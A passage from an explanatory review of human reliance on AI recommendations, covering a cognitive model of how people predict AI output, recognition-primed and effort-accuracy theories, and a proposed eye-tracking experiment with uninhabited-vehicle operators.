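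The model matched average results well. Across 12 conditions, its accuracy at predicting the AI system's output correlated at 0.91 with people's and was typically within two percentage points of it. When the task was to change the output, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical gap was 5.5 points. But the researchers had first fitted the model to each participant's answers, so these results show how well it can reproduce those participants' behaviour and don't test whether it can predict new people's.

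CoXAM predicted single answers much less accurately. Judging by the published fit scores, it typically gave a participant's actual prediction a probability of 58 to 62 percent, where a coin toss would give 50. People probably answer somewhat at random in a task like this, which limits how well any model can predict them, but the scores don't rule out other strategies that would produce similar averages.

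The same caution applies to the model's most striking estimate, that people with decision trees repeated an earlier change in about 43 percent of the trials where they had to change the output. The researchers inferred those 340 people's strategies from their answers rather than observing them directly, assuming that reading an item took one second and a calculation took two.

The task also differs from the physician's because participants had to work out the AI system's answer without deciding whether it was right. Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that a model of joint decisions would have to represent the person's own view of the truth, their view of the system, and trust. Such a model would also need to include recognition, since the participants were not experts in wine or mushrooms and the study hid what the two categories meant.

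### What the older models leave out

The recognition-primed decision (RPD) model explains where an expert's first option comes from, but not what happens when a machine supplies it. The physician might treat "Transfuse now" as her own first idea and go straight to imagining how it would work out. She might treat it as one more cue about the patient. Or, if she already has an idea, she might have to compare two options, which commanders in the fire studies seldom did.

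In the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, recognizing a situation gives an expert cues, expectancies and goals along with a typical action, whereas a bare recommendation gives only the action. An explanation could supply some of the rest, since weighted features point to cues and a projected outcome gives a physician something to expect. If she imagines a recommended transfusion without those expectations, she may miss the sign that it isn't working. RPD implies that expectations from an explanation would help, but leaves open whether they work as well as her own.

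Effort-accuracy theory has the opposite gap. It can explain why someone checks a recommendation, but not how recognition sets the cost of the check. Suppose a glance takes two seconds and settles the matter if the operator recognises the situation. If not, she needs another 36 seconds to compare all three vehicles:

Average time to check = 2 + (1 − chance of recognising the situation) × 36

An expert who recognises 80 percent of situations needs 9.2 seconds on average to check a recommendation, while a novice who recognises 10 percent needs 34.4. With a 12-second deadline, the expert could check 80 percent of recommendations and the novice 10 percent. An explanation that shortened the full comparison would save the novice more time, while one that helped people recognise the situation could let both skip the comparison.

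The 80 percent figure comes from neither theory. It depends on the person's experience and on the case, and people who decide at a glance can also be wrong. Todd's experiments with decision aids showed that people move towards a strategy when an aid makes it easier, but no participant could recognise the answer at a glance.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A direct test could give about 30 experienced operators of uninhabited vehicles missions like the one above. Each operator would see three versions of the screen: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with the recommended vehicle's scores highlighted, and the recommendation with all three vehicles' scores side by side. The raw scores would be available in every version, but operators would have to look for any that the explanation didn't show.

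Each version would appear under both a 12-second and a 40-second time limit. At the speeds measured in the job-candidate experiment, checking one vehicle against minimum standards takes about four seconds, and a full comparison takes about 36. People could therefore satisfice under either limit but make a full comparison only under the longer one.

Each of the six conditions would have 20 missions. The system would recommend the best vehicle in 16, an acceptable but not the best vehicle in two, and an unacceptable one in two. For each kind of error, one mission would be of a type the operators knew well and the other of an unfamiliar type. The system would be right 80 percent of the time in every condition, so differences in its reliability could not explain the results.

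The researchers would track the operators' eye movements during the missions, then replay some of the missions and ask the operators what they had been thinking. They would ask afterwards because thinking aloud would take up too much of a 12-second decision. On another day, the operators would do disguised versions of the same missions without advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that researchers need these unaided answers to compare people's performance with the best they could achieve by combining their own judgment with the system's. Asking the operators for an answer just before showing them the advice would be simpler, but could change how they used the advice.

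| Result | Most likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| With all scores side by side, operators look across the vehicles and reject more that are merely good enough | The explanation moved them from satisficing to comparing |
| With one vehicle's scores, they look mainly at that vehicle and reject only unacceptable ones | The explanation encouraged satisficing |
| They accept more of both kinds of error, but search as before | The explanation changed the answer and not the strategy |
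| In familiar missions, they look at the same cues first whatever the screen shows | They are still deciding by recognition |

Each condition would produce 60 decisions for each kind of error, roughly enough to detect a fall in acceptance from 75 to 50 percent, but not a much smaller one. Comparing familiar with unfamiliar missions would leave only 30 decisions in each group, so the researchers would have to combine conditions or recruit more experts. Eye movements could add some precision because the researchers would record them on every mission, including the 16 in each condition where the advice was right and every strategy could lead to the same answer.
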